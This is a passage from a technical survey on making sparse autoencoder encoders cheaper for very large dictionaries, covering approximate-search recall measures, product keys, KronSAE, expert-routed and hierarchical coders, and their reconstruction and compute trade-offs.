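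To capture this difference, Wang and colleagues propose Robustness-δ@K, the fraction of queries whose recall is at least δ:

Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with recall ≥ δ) / (number of queries)

K is the number of results requested, and the user sets δ to the lowest recall the application can tolerate. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the measure is the fraction of queries for which the search found at least one true neighbour. DiskANN scored 0.952 and ScaNN scored 0.991.

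The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute it to how the two kinds of index search. A graph walk can stop in the wrong region and miss every right answer, while a clustering index examines several clusters and usually finds at least some of the right answers. Puck, which combines clusters with a graph, also missed every answer to 3.4% of the MS MARCO questions.

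The wrong answers from HNSW, the graph index, were also worse. Wang and colleagues looked at text queries for which an index found at most 3 of the 10 nearest images. More than 41% of the images HNSW returned for these queries were outside the true top 100, compared with less than 2% for a plain clustering index. A longer candidate list reduced these failures but made the search much slower.

A language model answered the MS MARCO questions as accurately from passages retrieved by ScaNN at a recall of 0.90 as from passages retrieved by DiskANN at a recall of 0.96.

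For an encoder, this is a reason to prefer clusters to graphs, but Robustness-δ@K would be a weak test of either kind of index. Suppose a token has 64 active latents and the index finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The token's recall almost never falls below 0.75, so the index would look robust at any lower threshold. It would look equally robust if it always missed the same tenth of the dictionary and those latents were spread evenly over the tokens. Detecting that would require measuring recall separately for each latent.

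### Near-ties and the case against recall

Other researchers argue that recall is too strict. If the 100th and 101st nearest vectors are almost equally close, returning one instead of the other counts as an error even though it makes no practical difference. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, propose replacing recall with a measure based on distance:

1/Ratio@k = k / Σ (d̃_i / d_i)

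Here d_i is the distance to the ith true neighbour, d̃_i is the distance to the ith vector returned, and the sum is over all k positions. The measure equals 1 if the returned vectors are as close as the true neighbours, even if they are different vectors.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis tested five indexes on six datasets with k = 100. HNSW needed an average of 9.4 times as many distance computations to reach a recall of 0.95 as to reach a 1/Ratio of 0.95, and 33 times as many on a collection of images. For the other four indexes, the averages ranged from 1.9 to 3.2 times. The difference in speed usually grew with the number of results requested.

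They also tested whether low recall harms the tasks that rely on the search. In four image collections, they replaced up to 60 of each query's 100 nearest images with the next nearest ones. Recall fell to 0.4, but the share of retrieved images with the query's label fell by only 2% to 6%. When they gave a language model similarly altered sets of passages, the quality of its answers also barely changed.

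These experiments show that near misses are harmless in such tasks, but they do not show how often an index does worse, because they tested only near misses. At a recall of 0.4, every substitute came from ranks 101 to 160. The failures Wang and colleagues examined were much worse, with many of the returned vectors coming from a different region. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis object that Robustness-δ@K still ignores how close the returned vectors are, and that the user must choose δ.

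*Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (2026) proposes two intermediate measures. Semantic recall counts only the true neighbours that people or a language model judge relevant to the query. Tolerant recall counts a substitute as correct if its distance from the query is close enough to that of the neighbour it replaces. If a query has two strong matches and many weak ones, swaps among the weak ones do not lower tolerant recall, but losing a strong one does.

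Near-ties are common in encoding too. If 16 million scores followed a normal distribution, the 64th and 65th highest would typically differ by about 0.1%. Swapping those two latents would hardly change the reconstruction, so plain recall exaggerates some errors under TopK.

But 1/Ratio would be far too lenient, because active latents are only slightly closer to the activation than the others. In the idealized case with 64 active latents, an index that returned 64 random latents would score about 0.94. If it returned the 64 best unrelated latents and missed every active one, it would score about 0.97, above the 0.95 target that Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis use.

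A better measure for reconstruction is the share of the active latents' total strength that the search recovers. This gives little weight to errors near the cutoff but a lot to the loss of a strong latent. A monitor that relies on a particular latent, such as one for deception, needs the search to return that latent, and a politeness latent with a close score can't replace it. Substitution is less of a problem in image search, where one image of a landmark can replace another.

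### What carries over to encoders

VIBE retrieves 100 results per query, which suits sparse coders because they usually activate between 10 and a few hundred latents per token. Benchmarks that retrieve only the top 1 or top 10 are less useful. VIBE's datasets are also large enough to be relevant, although only two have more than 6 million vectors.

Vector width is a bigger difference between these benchmarks and Kimi K2's activations, which have 7,168 entries each. Most VIBE datasets have 1,024 entries per vector or fewer, and the attention datasets have only 128. Some fast methods fail to reach high recall at widths well below 7,168. SymphonyQG did not reach 95% recall on VIBE's image dataset with 2,048 entries. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis found that its recall was close to zero on text vectors with 3,072 entries, which they attribute to errors in its compressed codes. A method's ranking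 at 768 entries may therefore not hold at 7,168.

Speeds measured on one CPU core are a poor guide to the speed of an encoder that processes thousands of tokens at once on GPUs. Even on a GPU, skipping work reduces time by less than it reduces operations. The attention index of Mazaré and colleagues needed about 20 times fewer operations than exact attention on an H100, but the time fell only from 50 microseconds to 18. They attribute this to extra overheads in their program and better optimization of the exact version. An index used for encoding would have to beat dense matrix multiplication, which is similarly well optimized. Benchmark results are therefore more useful for estimating what fraction of the dictionary an index must examine than for predicting how long encoding will take.

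An encoder has a clear advantage over the applications in these benchmarks because its stored vectors never change. Attention keys are new for every text, so an attention index has to be quick to build. According to Mazaré and colleagues, building a RoarGraph index takes several minutes for a text of 100,000 tokens, which is worthwhile only if the same text is used repeatedly. In VIBE, a standard HNSW index for MS MARCO took 8.6 hours to build on one core, while the fastest clustering indexes took less than 10 minutes. For a dictionary that will encode billions of tokens, either build time is negligible because the index is built only once. The engineer can therefore use a slow construction method, a large sample of activations and a separate trained network for choosing clusters. However, the text being encoded can still change, so an index fitted to last year's transcripts needs testing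 on new ones.

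## Training encoders whose latents share parts

An index for a finished dictionary can use only the structure already in its encoder rows, but an engineer training a new dictionary can choose that structure. For example, the engineer can build every encoder row from parts that many latents share, so that scoring the parts is enough to find the best latents. This requires a new training run, and the labels and tests from an existing dictionary do not carry over.

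### Product keys

The method comes from memory layers, which are language model layers that hold a large table of stored vectors. Each stored vector has a key, and for each token the layer fetches the few vectors whose keys have the largest inner products with a query. The keys correspond to encoder rows, and the stored vectors correspond to decoder vectors. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation this search needs by combining two small sets of half-keys into one very large set of keys.

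For a sparse coder with 2^20 latents and k = 64, it works as follows:

1. Two small encoders, A and B, have 1,024 rows each. Each latent stands for one row of A paired with one row of B, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 2^20 latents.
2. The encoder scores all 2,048 rows against the activation.
3. It keeps the 64 highest scores from A and the 64 highest from B.
4. It adds each kept score from A to each kept score from B, which gives 4,096 sums.
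5. It keeps the 64 highest sums. These are the active latents and their strengths.

Exact encoding with an ordinary dictionary of this size scores about a million rows, 512 times as many. At Kimi K2's width of 7,168, the encoder weights shrink from 15 GB to 29 MB, or from 240 GB to 117 MB with 2^24 latents. The decoder still has a separate vector for every latent, so it doesn't shrink, but a monitor that needs only the list of active latents can omit it.

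Unlike clustering, product keys save a lot of time even on batches of one or two hundred tokens, because every token uses the same few thousand rows. They also suit training, whereas an approximate index needs rebuilding as the keys change. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) chose product keys for this reason in *Memory Layers at Scale* and scaled a memory layer to 64 million keys.

### Why the search is exact

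In this small example, A and B each have three rows, and k = 2. The numbers in brackets are the row scores, and each cell holds one latent's score.

| | B1 (1.0) | B2 (0.7) | B3 (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (2.0) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| A2 (1.5) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| A3 (0.2) | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The encoder keeps A1, A2, B1 and B2, computes the four sums in the top left corner and returns 3.0 and 2.7, which are also the two highest of all nine sums. A latent that uses A3 can't be in the top two, because the two latents that combine the same B row with A1 and A2 both score higher. In general, if a latent's A row is not among the top k A rows, or its B row is not among the top k B rows, at least k other latents score higher.

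The guarantee requires each latent's score to be exactly the sum of two row scores. Each row of A and B can have its own bias, but the guarantee would no longer hold if each latent had a separate bias. An encoder with one global cutoff can also search exactly, by sorting both lists and adding scores from the top until the sums fall below the cutoff. If each latent has its own cutoff, the encoder can use the lowest one to collect candidates, then check each candidate against its own cutoff.

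### What pairs of rows cannot express

A product key encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder in which the row of latent (i, j) is a_i + b_j. The search has 100% recall by construction, but training can't choose each row's direction freely because every row must be a sum of this form.

With 2^20 latents, 2,048 vectors determine about a million rows. For any four latents at the corners of a rectangle in the grid, three of the rows determine the fourth. The rows also span at most 2,047 dimensions. At Kimi K2's width of 7,168, the encoder is therefore unaffected by at least 5,121 dimensions of the activation, and it cannot detect a feature whose direction lies entirely within them. Avoiding this limit at that width takes about 12.9 million latents.

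Pairing also restricts which latents can be active together. Huang, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, point out that the second-highest-scoring latent always shares a row or a column with the highest. In the table, the scores of (A1, B1) and (A2, B2) add up to 5.2, and so do those of (A1, B2) and (A2, B1). At least one of the latter two must therefore score as high as the lower-scoring of the first two. If a token contains two features whose latents share no part, the encoder cannot activate both latents without also activating a third that may be unrelated to the text.

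The restriction grows with the number of features. If m active latents share no parts with one another, the encoder must activate at least m(m + 1)/2 latents. With k = 64, at most 10 of the active latents can have no parts in common. A coder with a global cutoff would have to activate at least 2,080 latents to represent 64 such features. Training can reduce the problem by putting features that often occur together in the same row or column, but it cannot do this for every combination of features in ordinary text.

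Using several smaller grids relaxes the limit, because latents in different grids do not constrain one another. With 64 grids of 128 × 128 latents, the encoder scores 16,384 rows instead of 2,048, which is still 64 times fewer than exact encoding. Huang and colleagues instead replaced the sum with a more flexible combination of several scores per row. This rules out an exact two-stage search, so they had to use an approximate one.

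### The EleutherAI experiment

EleutherAI tested product keys on SmolLM 2 135M, a small language model with a width of 576. It trained skip transcoders (transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output) at three layers, using about 0.3 billion tokens for each transcoder. The number of latents was 32 to 512 times the model's width in the product key versions, or about 18,000 to 295,000, and 16 to 128 times the width in the ordinary versions. Both small encoders in EleutherAI's code take the whole activation as input, whereas Lample's design compares each set of half-keys with only half of the query.

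Product key coders trained faster than ordinary ones even with up to four times as many latents. They needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, but over part of the size range they still reached it sooner. This advantage was not consistent across the three layers, and the largest product key coders took longer to train than ordinary coders that reconstructed better. The trends during training suggested that the product key coders would never catch up. The researchers were unsure whether the method was worth using.

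Limited memory caused part of the slowdown. At an expansion factor of 512, the GPU could hold only 2 sequences per batch, compared with 32 for most of the smaller coders. The training schedule probably contributed too. EleutherAI started k at four times the model's width, or 2,304, and lowered it over the first four fifths of training. The largest coder has only about 544 rows in each small encoder. By that schedule, k exceeded the number of rows for nearly two thirds of the run, so the search had to compute every latent's sum.

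A trained encoder does not have this problem. With k = 128, the largest coder scores about 1,088 rows and 16,384 pairs instead of 295,000 rows. EleutherAI measured training time, so its results understate how much product keys could speed up encoding. The results are more informative about reconstruction, where the product key coders did worse at a given size. EleutherAI has released the trained coders, so anyone can time the encoders.

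The product key coders scored slightly higher on interpretability. To measure this, a language model explained 200 random latents from each coder using examples of their activity, then used each explanation to predict where the latent was active. Latents that shared a part had more similar explanations than latents that did not. Their decoder vectors also tended to have cosines of larger magnitude, positive or negative, although nothing in the design ties the decoder vectors together. Grouping latents by shared part could help a researcher browse a large dictionary.

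Lample and colleagues got a much better result in a language model. With 147,000 memory slots, product keys gave a perplexity of 20.7, compared with 22.1 for ordinary keys. With product keys the model used 99.6% of the slots, but with ordinary keys it used only 10.1%. Sharing parts probably helped because each half-key gets trained whenever the model uses any slot that shares it, so fewer slots go dead.

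The difference is probably because the rest of a language model trains together with its memory layer and can learn to produce queries that suit the grid, while a sparse coder has to encode activations from a model that never adapted to it. Product keys therefore remain common inside language models. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that uses them and keeps learning while the model runs. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, used the same kind of search to select a few neurons per token in every feedforward layer. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug could study the selected neurons without training a sparse coder.

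### KronSAE

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which uses many small grids and multiplies scores instead of adding them. KronSAE divides the dictionary into h groups called heads, each with m "base" rows and n "extension" rows. Here n no longer stands for the size of the dictionary. The scores of these rows are called pre-latents. Each pair of a base row and an extension row in the same head forms a latent, so h(m + n) pre-latents generate hmn latents.

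If u is the score of the base row and v is the score of the extension row, the latent's value is

√(u × v) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise

The latent therefore works like a logical AND. Suppose one part detects medicine and the other detects deception. A text about medicine alone might score 5 and 0, while a text with a little of both scores 2 and 2. A product key encoder would add the scores and rank the first text higher, 5 to 4, whereas KronSAE gives the first text 0 and the second 2.

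A head that Kurochkin and colleagues examined shows how this can separate meanings. One of its base rows responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual concepts. It formed a latent for directions when combined with an extension row for regions and directions, and a latent for spirituality when combined with another that responded to spiritual concepts. But a third combination produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which no one would have predicted from either part's description. The parts were generally harder to interpret than the latents they formed.

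#### Cost and reconstruction

Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAE and ordinary TopK coders on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 2^14 to 2^16 latents. KronSAE cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. Increasing m and n saved more computation but tended to worsen reconstruction. Versions with m = 1 came closest to ordinary coders but save no computation, because they compute h(1 + n) pre-latents to generate only hn latents.

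The design worked less well with JumpReLU. At an average of 32 active latents, adding the KronSAE encoder raised explained variance from 0.809 to 0.814 for a TopK coder but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.790 for a JumpReLU coder.

KronSAE's saving depends on head size, not dictionary size. The table gives the resources needed for 2^24 latents at a width of 7,168.

| Encoder | Rows scored | Share of exact encoding | Encoder weights | Latents that share each part |
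|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 million | 100% | 240 GB | 1 |
| KronSAE, 4 × 4 heads | 8.4 million | 50% | 120 GB | 4 |
| KronSAE, 16 × 16 heads | 2.1 million | 12.5% | 30 GB | 16 |
| KronSAE, 64 × 64 heads | 520,000 | 3% | 7.5 GB | 64 |
| Product keys, one grid | 8,192 | 0.05% | 0.1 GB | 4,096 |

With 4 × 4 heads, KronSAE saves no more than an 8-bit scan of an ordinary dictionary does, and the scan needs no retraining. The larger heads in the table would save much more, but Kurochkin and colleagues tested m only up to 8 and dictionaries only up to 65,536 latents. Nobody knows how much worse reconstruction would be with large heads in a dictionary 256 times as big.

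Their code also computes the value of every latent before TopK selects from them. This adds little work at 65,536 latents, but at 2^24 latents a batch of 8,192 tokens would again produce 275 GB of values at 16 bits each.

An encoder could avoid this step without losing accuracy. The highest latent in a head combines the head's highest base score with its highest extension score, so one multiplication per head is enough to find it. The top k latents can come only from the k heads with the highest maxima. With k = 64 and heads of 4 × 4 latents, the encoder would compute one value for each head and then at most 1,024 more. Scoring the pre-latents would still take nearly all of the arithmetic.

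#### Absorption

Kurochkin and colleagues present KronSAE mainly as a way to get better latents, with reduced computation as a side benefit. It may reduce absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion latent activates instead. Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring, since a general latent for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

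On Gemma-2-2B, with 2^14 latents and between 8 and 64 active per token, KronSAE coders tended to show less absorption than ordinary TopK coders but split concepts into several latents about as often. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower absorption, though they did not test either separately. A specific latent can be active only when both of its parts are, which limits its ability to fire in place of a general one. Related latents also tend to end up in the same head, which may reduce absorption between heads.

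### Rare features and shared parts

Neither EleutherAI nor Kurochkin and colleagues reported results separately for rare latents, so any claim about how shared parts affect rare features rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

In a product key encoder with 2^20 latents and k = 64, each row of A belongs to 1,024 latents, which together are active about once every 16 tokens on average. A latent that is active on one in ten million tokens accounts for about one in 625,000 of the activations that train the row of A it uses, so training will fit that row almost entirely to the other latents. In a KronSAE encoder of the same size with 4 × 4 heads, the same latent would account for about one in 2,400 of the activations that train a row it uses.

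This is harmless if the rare feature is a combination of common ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many latents break down into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If deception about medicine is a combination of deception and medicine, an encoder with shared parts could learn to detect it from very few examples, because it would already have learned both parts from common text. An ordinary encoder would have to learn the feature's whole row from those few examples.

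These encoders may miss a rare feature whose direction is unrelated to any common part. To detect the feature, at least one part must respond to that direction. In a product key encoder, all 1,024 latents with that part would then score higher whenever the feature appeared, and they could take up all 64 places in the encoding. This would usually make the reconstruction worse, so training may keep the direction out of the shared parts. In KronSAE, fewer latents would respond by mistake, but the right one activates only if both of its parts have positive scores. If either part has adapted to its more common uses and gives a negative score on the rare text, the latent stays inactive however high the other part scores.

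Leask and colleagues also have evidence that such features may exist. When they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. However, the test does not show that these latents are indivisible. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues classed a latent as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. An equal mixture of three perpendicular latents from the smaller dictionary would also count as novel, because its cosine with each of them is only 0.58.

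Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, discourages latents from sharing parts, arguing that safety applications need each latent to represent a single concept. The method penalizes a latent if a small second dictionary can easily rebuild its decoder vector from shared parts. On GPT-2 large, the penalty raised automated interpretability scores by 7.6% but made reconstruction slightly worse. In one case, it split a latent for the word "too" into one for "excessively" and another for "also".

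Interpretability scores rose both when EleutherAI and Kurochkin et al. built sharing into the encoder and when Levinson discouraged it in the decoder. The two changes are compatible, because an encoder with shared parts can still have independent decoder vectors. But since scores rose in both cases, a good average interpretability score is weak evidence about rare features. Recall doesn't show whether the latents can represent a rare feature either, because a product key search always finds the latents with the highest search scores, even if none of them can represent it.

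One possible remedy is to combine the two kinds of encoder. A dictionary of 2^24 latents with product keys could also include 65,536 ordinary latents, each with its own unrestricted row. The encoder would then score about 74,000 rows per token, still about 230 times fewer than exact encoding requires. The engineer would have to train the ordinary latents on text rich in the rare features of interest, because otherwise they would probably come to represent common features.

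## Training encoders that open only part of the dictionary

Product key encoders and KronSAE share parts between latents, so their search still covers the whole dictionary. Other designs divide the dictionary into sections and open only a few for each token. The encoder never scores the latents in the closed sections, so those latents stay inactive even if they fit the token well.

These encoders learn their latents together with the rule for choosing which sections of the dictionary to open, so each can adapt to the other. A clustering index also opens only some sections, but it works with a dictionary that has already been trained. Most of the jointly trained designs borrow from mixture-of-experts language models such as Kimi K2, in which a router sends each token to a few expert subnetworks. In a sparse coder, each expert is a small dictionary.

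### Sending each activation to one expert

Mudide and colleagues built the simplest version, the Switch sparse autoencoder. It divides n latents evenly among N experts and processes an activation as follows:

1. The router subtracts its own learned offset from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per expert. A softmax turns the N results into probabilities that add up to 1.
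2. The encoder opens the expert with the highest probability.
3. It scores the n/N latents in that expert and keeps the k highest.
4. The expert's decoder produces a reconstruction from those k latents, and the coder multiplies it by the expert's probability before adding b_pre.

The multiplication in step 4 makes the router trainable. A tiny change in the router's weights rarely changes which expert ranks first, so the choice of expert provides no gradient. But the change does affect the top expert's probability, and therefore the reconstruction.

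With n latents divided among N experts, the encoder scores N + n/N rows per token instead of n. For 2^24 latents and 64 experts, it scores about 262,000 rows, 64 times fewer than exact encoding. The row count is lowest when N is the square root of n. With 4,096 experts of 4,096 latents each, the encoder scores 8,192 rows, the same as a product key encoder of that size.

Training a router has a known problem, which Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, describe for language models. Only the chosen experts receive tokens and gradients, so an early imbalance can starve some experts while the router keeps choosing others. Mudide and colleagues therefore add a load-balancing term to the reconstruction loss:

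α × N × Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the term's strength. With four experts and an even split, every f_i and P_i is 1/4 and N times the sum is 1. If the router gives the first expert a probability of 0.7 on every token, all the tokens go to that expert and the value rises to 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The fractions f_i have no gradient because they come from all-or-nothing choices, so training lowers the loss by reducing the probabilities of overused experts. In the Switch coder, this term also improved reconstruction.

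Mudide and colleagues trained their coders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens of web text. In one comparison, each expert was as wide as the whole TopK coder, so a Switch coder with eight experts had 196,608 latents but used about the same compute per token as a TopK coder with 24,576. The Switch coder reached the TopK coder's final error in less than a fifth of the training steps. Going by the trend of error against compute, Switch coders matched the error of TopK coders with about a tenth of the compute.

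When both coders had 24,576 latents, however, Mudide and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations more accurately, whether the other coder divided its latents among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. The gap in accuracy was larger for activations from attention and MLP layers.

A Switch coder thus saves computation by using more memory, which suits a team with spare GPU memory. But at Kimi K2's width, the encoder for a dictionary of 16 million latents already takes 240 GB, and a team that cannot fit more latents would get a better reconstruction from TopK.

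### Why experts learn the same latents

About 5% to 10% of the latents in the Switch coders were near-duplicates of other latents. Some duplication is unavoidable because each token is encoded using only one expert's latents. A feature that appears in tokens routed to every expert, such as "plural noun", needs a latent in each expert.

Duplicated features waste more of the dictionary as experts get smaller. Suppose every expert needs the same 100 common features. If 24,576 latents are split into 16 experts, each expert has 1,536 latents, and the copies of the common features take up 6.5% of the dictionary. With 128 experts of 192 latents each, they take up 52%.

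Load balancing can add to the duplication. With 128 experts, an even split gives each expert about 0.8% of the tokens. If 10% of the text is computer code, about 13 experts have to handle it, and each needs its own latents for the features common to most code.

Duplicates also make a dictionary harder to use. If a concept has a copy in each of 16 experts, and its tokens are spread evenly across them, someone who watches only one copy sees about 1 in 16 of the concept's occurrences.

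One remedy is to keep an expert open for every token. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey of language models with this structure, gives the same explanation for duplication and describes how the DeepSeekMoE design reduces it with shared experts that process every token. When readers of the Switch work proposed a shared expert, Mudide agreed that opening only one expert per token forces experts to learn redundant latents, and planned to try the idea. In the example with 16 experts, moving the 100 general latents into a shared expert would free 1,500 latents, and the encoder would score only 100 more per token.

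### Opening several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) opens several experts for each token. The encoder scores all the latents in the opened experts, and a single TopK keeps the k highest scores, so one expert can supply most of the kept latents while another supplies none. The coder multiplies each expert's output by its router probability and adds the results.

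For "apples" in the sentence "I love apples but hate oranges completely", the router opened eight of 64 or more experts. The eight strongest latents came from four of those experts. One expert supplied latents for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Another supplied a latent for words ending in "s", a third supplied two latents for the company Apple, and the fourth supplied a latent with no clear meaning. A Switch coder would have needed all eight latents in one expert.

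Xu and colleagues call a latent redundant if its cosine similarity with any other latent exceeds 0.9. The share of redundant latents was high when the router opened one expert and much lower when it opened two or more. Their full design had 99% less redundancy than earlier coders that used experts. With one expert open, similar tokens often activated entirely different sets of latents because each expert had its own versions of the same latents. Similar tokens shared more latents when several experts were open.

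Most of the benefit came from opening a second expert. Opening more improved reconstruction only slightly, and opening 16 made it worse when k was small.

Features can still be duplicated when a router opens several experts per token. If it opens eight of 256 experts and spreads the load evenly, each expert is open on about 3% of tokens. A feature present on 40% of tokens, like the densest latent in GPT-2 small, would still need copies in at least 13 experts. Duplicates can also form within an expert, as with the two latents for Apple.

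The design has a second component, called feature scaling, which makes the rows within an expert less alike. If w̄ is the average of an expert's encoder rows, the coder replaces each row w with

w̄ + (1 + ω)(w − w̄)

where training sets ω. It always became positive, which pushes the rows away from their average. At an L0 of 16, feature scaling cut the share of redundant latents by more than half. It also fixed most of the trouble with 16 open experts. An ordinary encoder could represent the scaled rows too, so the benefit must come from easier training. The scaling adds no work to a finished encoder, because an engineer can compute the new rows once and store them.

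The reconstruction results are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues divided 24,576 latents into 64, 128 or 256 experts and opened two, four or eight of them respectively, so the encoder always scored 768 latents. Its squared error was 37% to 43% lower than that of the next best coder at L0 values of 32 to 128. But the TopK coder in this comparison had only 768 latents, to match the computation, which is no more than the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations. Nobody has compared the multi-expert design with a TopK coder of 24,576 latents. Switch coders did worse than TopK coders when both had the same number of latents.

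On one measure, the TopK coder did about as well as the multi-expert coder, which had 32 times as many latents. Replacing GPT-2's activations with either coder's reconstructions did about the same harm to the model's predictions on biomedical questions, a subject far from the training text.

In the same experiments, a Switch coder with 32 experts of 768 latents each did not beat the TopK coder with 768 latents. But Mudide and colleagues found that Switch was clearly better when compute was equal. The size of the experts may explain the disagreement. If every expert needs its own copy of 100 general latents, those copies fill 13% of an expert with 768 latents but only 0.4% of one with 24,576.

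### Scoring children only when their parent is active

A router uses computation to produce scores that have no meaning of their own. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary latents as the router instead. Its hierarchical coder has a top level of parent latents, each with its own small dictionary of children. For example, one parent responds to airports, and its children include "US airport" and "airport size".

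To encode an activation, the coder:

1. scores every parent and keeps the k highest,
2. multiplies the activation by a small matrix that belongs to each active parent, which reduces it to s numbers,
3. scores that parent's children on those s numbers and keeps the highest,
4. adds up the decoder vectors of the active parents and the contributions of their children.

If there are m parents with c children each, and activations have d entries, the encoder needs about

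m·d + k·s·d + k·c·s

multiplications. The three terms are for scoring the parents, reducing the activation and scoring the children. Decoding adds roughly k·s·d + k·d more.

Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304. With 8,192 parents, 64 children each, k = 32 and s = 8, the three encoder terms are 18.9 million, 590,000 and 16,000 multiplications. The children add 3% to the multiplications needed to score the parents. The dictionary has about 530,000 latents, counting both parents and children, and an ordinary encoder with that many latents would need 63 times as many multiplications.

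This design avoids the main weakness of clustering, where a cluster's centre barely responds to one active member. Muchane and colleagues build on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If so, the parent's score is high whenever a child is relevant. A small extra loss trains the parents to reconstruct the activation without their children, so that they are useful latents as well as routers.

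The search still fails if the parent just misses the top k, because the encoder then skips all its children. Only one child per parent can be active, so a token cannot activate both "US airport" and "airport size". Each set of 64 children also responds to only eight directions of the activation, which limits what the children can detect.

#### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion activations from layer 20, from Wikipedia articles in many languages. A hierarchical coder with 64 children per parent reconstructed them about as well as an ordinary TopK coder with 32,000 latents, using a quarter of the compute. That reduction in compute implies about 8,000 parents, as in the example above. The hierarchical coder therefore used about 530,000 latents to match the error of about 32,000 ordinary ones, and at equal error the reduction was fourfold instead of 63-fold.

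Even the fourfold figure is slightly overstated. Both coders kept 32 top-level latents per token, but the hierarchical one could also add one child for each, giving it up to 64 active latents.

The hierarchy did reduce duplication across languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical coder and 3.1 in the ordinary one, and the other language pairs showed the same pattern. The hierarchical coder also had less absorption in a test based on the first letters of words.

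*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to as many as four levels, with a latent active only if its parent is. The tree is meant to organise latents, but an encoder could also use it to save computation by skipping the children of inactive parents. The results point to two difficulties. The rigid structure left many latents dead, even though training periodically moved dead children to parents that needed more of them. A child can also end up depending on a parent with an unrelated meaning. For example, a parent latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever its child for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. A search can still find the child if the parent is active, but a weakly active parent can easily fall below a TopK cutoff, and the search then misses the child too.

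### Reusing a language model's own router

If the language model is itself a mixture of experts, its router already selects a few experts for each token. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) use that selection to determine which sections of the dictionary to open. Their design, NR-SAE, needs no router of its own and no load-balancing term.

The test used block 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the model sends each token to eight of 128 experts. Each expert has a bank of 512 latents. When an expert runs, its bank encodes the expert's output and keeps up to four latents. Therefore, 8 × 512 = 4,096 of the 65,536 latents are available to each token, and at most 32 activate.

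Bistras and Johnson compared NR-SAE with three controls that kept the same number of latents per token. The wide control scored all 65,536 of its latents, which were split into eight banks of 8,192. It assigned banks to experts by rank, so the first bank always encoded the output of the expert that the model's router ranked first. The narrow control also assigned banks by rank but had only 512 latents per bank. The shuffled control had the same banks as NR-SAE but randomly reassigned them to experts for every text sequence. The table gives the share of variance explained after ten million training tokens. The transcoder versions predicted each expert's output from the layer's input.

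| Design | Latents scored | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide control | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow control | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled control | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE did better than the wide control while scoring one-sixteenth as many latents. The shuffled control did poorly, which shows that the benefit depends on a stable match between banks and experts, not merely on having 128 banks.

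Some of the advantage comes from the model's architecture, because each expert's output lies in a space of at most 704 dimensions out of 2,816, so a bank has a much smaller space to cover than a dictionary for all the experts. The runs also lasted only 611 training updates, and the wide control might catch up with more training. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the latents are interpretable or whether different banks learned the same ones.

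Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 experts per token. With the same method, an encoder for this model would score about 350,000 of the dictionary's 16.8 million latents, or one in 48. However, NR-SAE describes only what the experts add at one layer, so it cannot replace a dictionary for the residual stream, which also carries the output of every earlier layer and of the attention sublayers.

### Operations saved and time saved

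Published results for the four designs come from dictionaries much smaller than 16 million latents, and they say little about speed.

| Design | Latents scored per token | Largest dictionary tested | Reconstruction at equal width | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 24,576 | 196,608 | Worse than TopK | Operation counts only |
| Multi-expert | 768 | 24,576 | Not compared | Operation counts only |
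| Hierarchical | About 10,000 | About 530,000 | Not compared; equal to TopK with about 32,000 | Trained slightly faster than TopK |
| NR-SAE | 4,096 | 65,536 | Better than the wide control | Trained 10–12% slower than the wide control |

NR-SAE is the clearest case of reducing operations without saving time. The autoencoder took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much accelerator time to train as the wide control, and the transcoder took 1.10 to 1.16 times as much. If scoring took half of the control's training time, scoring a sixteenth as many latents should have cut the total by 47%. Under that assumption, an NR-SAE run that was 11% slower spent time equal to 58% of the control's total on additional work.

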